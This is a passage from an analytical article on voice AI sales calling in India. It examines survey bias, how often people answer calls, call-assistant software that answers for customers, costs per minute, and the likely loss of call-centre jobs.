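In the Nasscom and Krisp survey of October 2026, 31% of organisations used voice AI in limited production and 13% at scale. Neither IANS nor Business Standard's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India, moves beyond experimentation* (2026) reports how many organisations took part or how the researchers chose them.

The sample size matters most for findings about small groups. If 100 organisations answered, only 13 were using the technology at scale, and about four of those (30%) reported higher revenue. If 500 answered, about 20 did.

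Both sponsors benefit from optimistic findings because Nasscom represents the industry and Krisp sells voice AI. Krisp expects India to become its largest market for deployments, according to Business Standard's *India set to become Krisp's largest voice AI deployment market* (2026). Companies that already use voice AI may also have been more willing to answer. If so, the true share at scale is lower than 13%, which would support Dharnidharka's claim that the market is at an early stage.

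Other answers are encouraging for vendors. About 41% of organisations combine their own teams with outside suppliers and another 29% develop voice AI jointly with partners, so few seem to do without vendors altogether. About 68% said they had recovered their investment within six to 24 months. More than a third already support at least three Indian languages in live use, which suits Arrowhead but also means that supporting several languages is no longer unusual.

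Two-thirds of organisations expect to increase their investment by up to 50%, which looks modest next to the investor's case. If spending in Indian finance grew by the full 50% every year from $50 million, it would take about ten years to reach $3 billion. New customers could shorten that time, and falling prices could lengthen it.

### Customers who don't pick up

Voice agents are useful for sales only if people answer the phone. Business Today's *79% of Indians avoid unknown business calls, creating new challenge for brands* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 consumers in 17 Indian cities, in which 79% said they avoid business calls from unknown numbers. Truecaller commissioned the survey and benefits from that finding because it sells caller identification to businesses.

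Actual behaviour seems less extreme. DialNexa reports that people picked up about 48% of calls from new numbers across the first 1,000 leads, and that repeated attempts reached more than 70% of leads in some campaigns. These people may have asked for information, unlike the average consumer. Each retry also annoys some of the people who chose not to answer.

Some customers now have software that answers their phone calls. Equal AI, an Indian call assistant, raised $30 million in June 2026, according to VCCircle's *AI call assistant startup Equal raises Series B funding* (2026). That is ten times Arrowhead's round, and the product can answer calls from Arrowhead's agents before they reach the customer.

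When a call assistant answers, the voice agent may spend half a minute talking to another program. At Rs 6 a minute this costs the lender only Rs 3, but it distorts the conversion rate. Suppose 480 of 1,000 leads answer and 24 buy, a rate of 5%. If assistants take 100 of those calls and pass none on, the software may still count 480 answered calls, while sales fall to 19 and the rate to 4%. The lender might then rewrite a good script, when the rate fell because fewer people heard it.

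Cheap calling probably makes this worse. An extra call costs a lender a few rupees and might bring in a sale, so each lender has a reason to make it. If they all do, customers get more calls, answer fewer and install more assistants. When people made the calls, the problem was limited because each extra call took up somebody's working time. TRAI's rules and consent requirements are now a more important limit. Lenders with a good reputation have the most to lose if people stop answering.

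An assistant could still help a lender or insurer whose call is welcome. It might tell a policyholder that her insurer called about a renewal due on Friday, so she could call back. A seller she had never heard of would have a much harder time reaching her to offer a new policy.

### The people who make the calls now

Vendors would earn much of the $3 billion by doing work that people do now. Arrowhead's unnamed health insurance client no longer uses human callers, but at the renewals client, many of the new calls went to customers nobody had been calling.

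Hiring in India's wider business process management industry has already slowed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the industry had added fewer than 17,000 workers in each of the previous two years, compared with 130,000 in 2022–23, citing figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital. Weak demand from foreign clients may explain part of the drop, and most of the drop came before voice agents could hold a long sales conversation. The figures also cover far more than phone sales for Indian banks.

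Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, sees voice AI as a chance for Indian firms to run multilingual customer service for clients abroad. Some callers could move into checking transcripts, handling transferred calls or closing difficult sales. But if software takes 80% of the calls and one reviewer can check the work of ten former callers, a team of 100 callers would shrink to 20 callers and eight reviewers.

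Prices will probably decide how quickly AI agents replace human callers. At about Rs 6 a minute, a lender saves little by replacing a competent caller and may prefer to use agents for the leads its staff never reach. At Re 1 or Rs 2, it would have a strong reason to replace most of its callers, unless the agents sold much less. Prices that low would also leave Arrowhead and its rivals with a much smaller market than Stellaris described.
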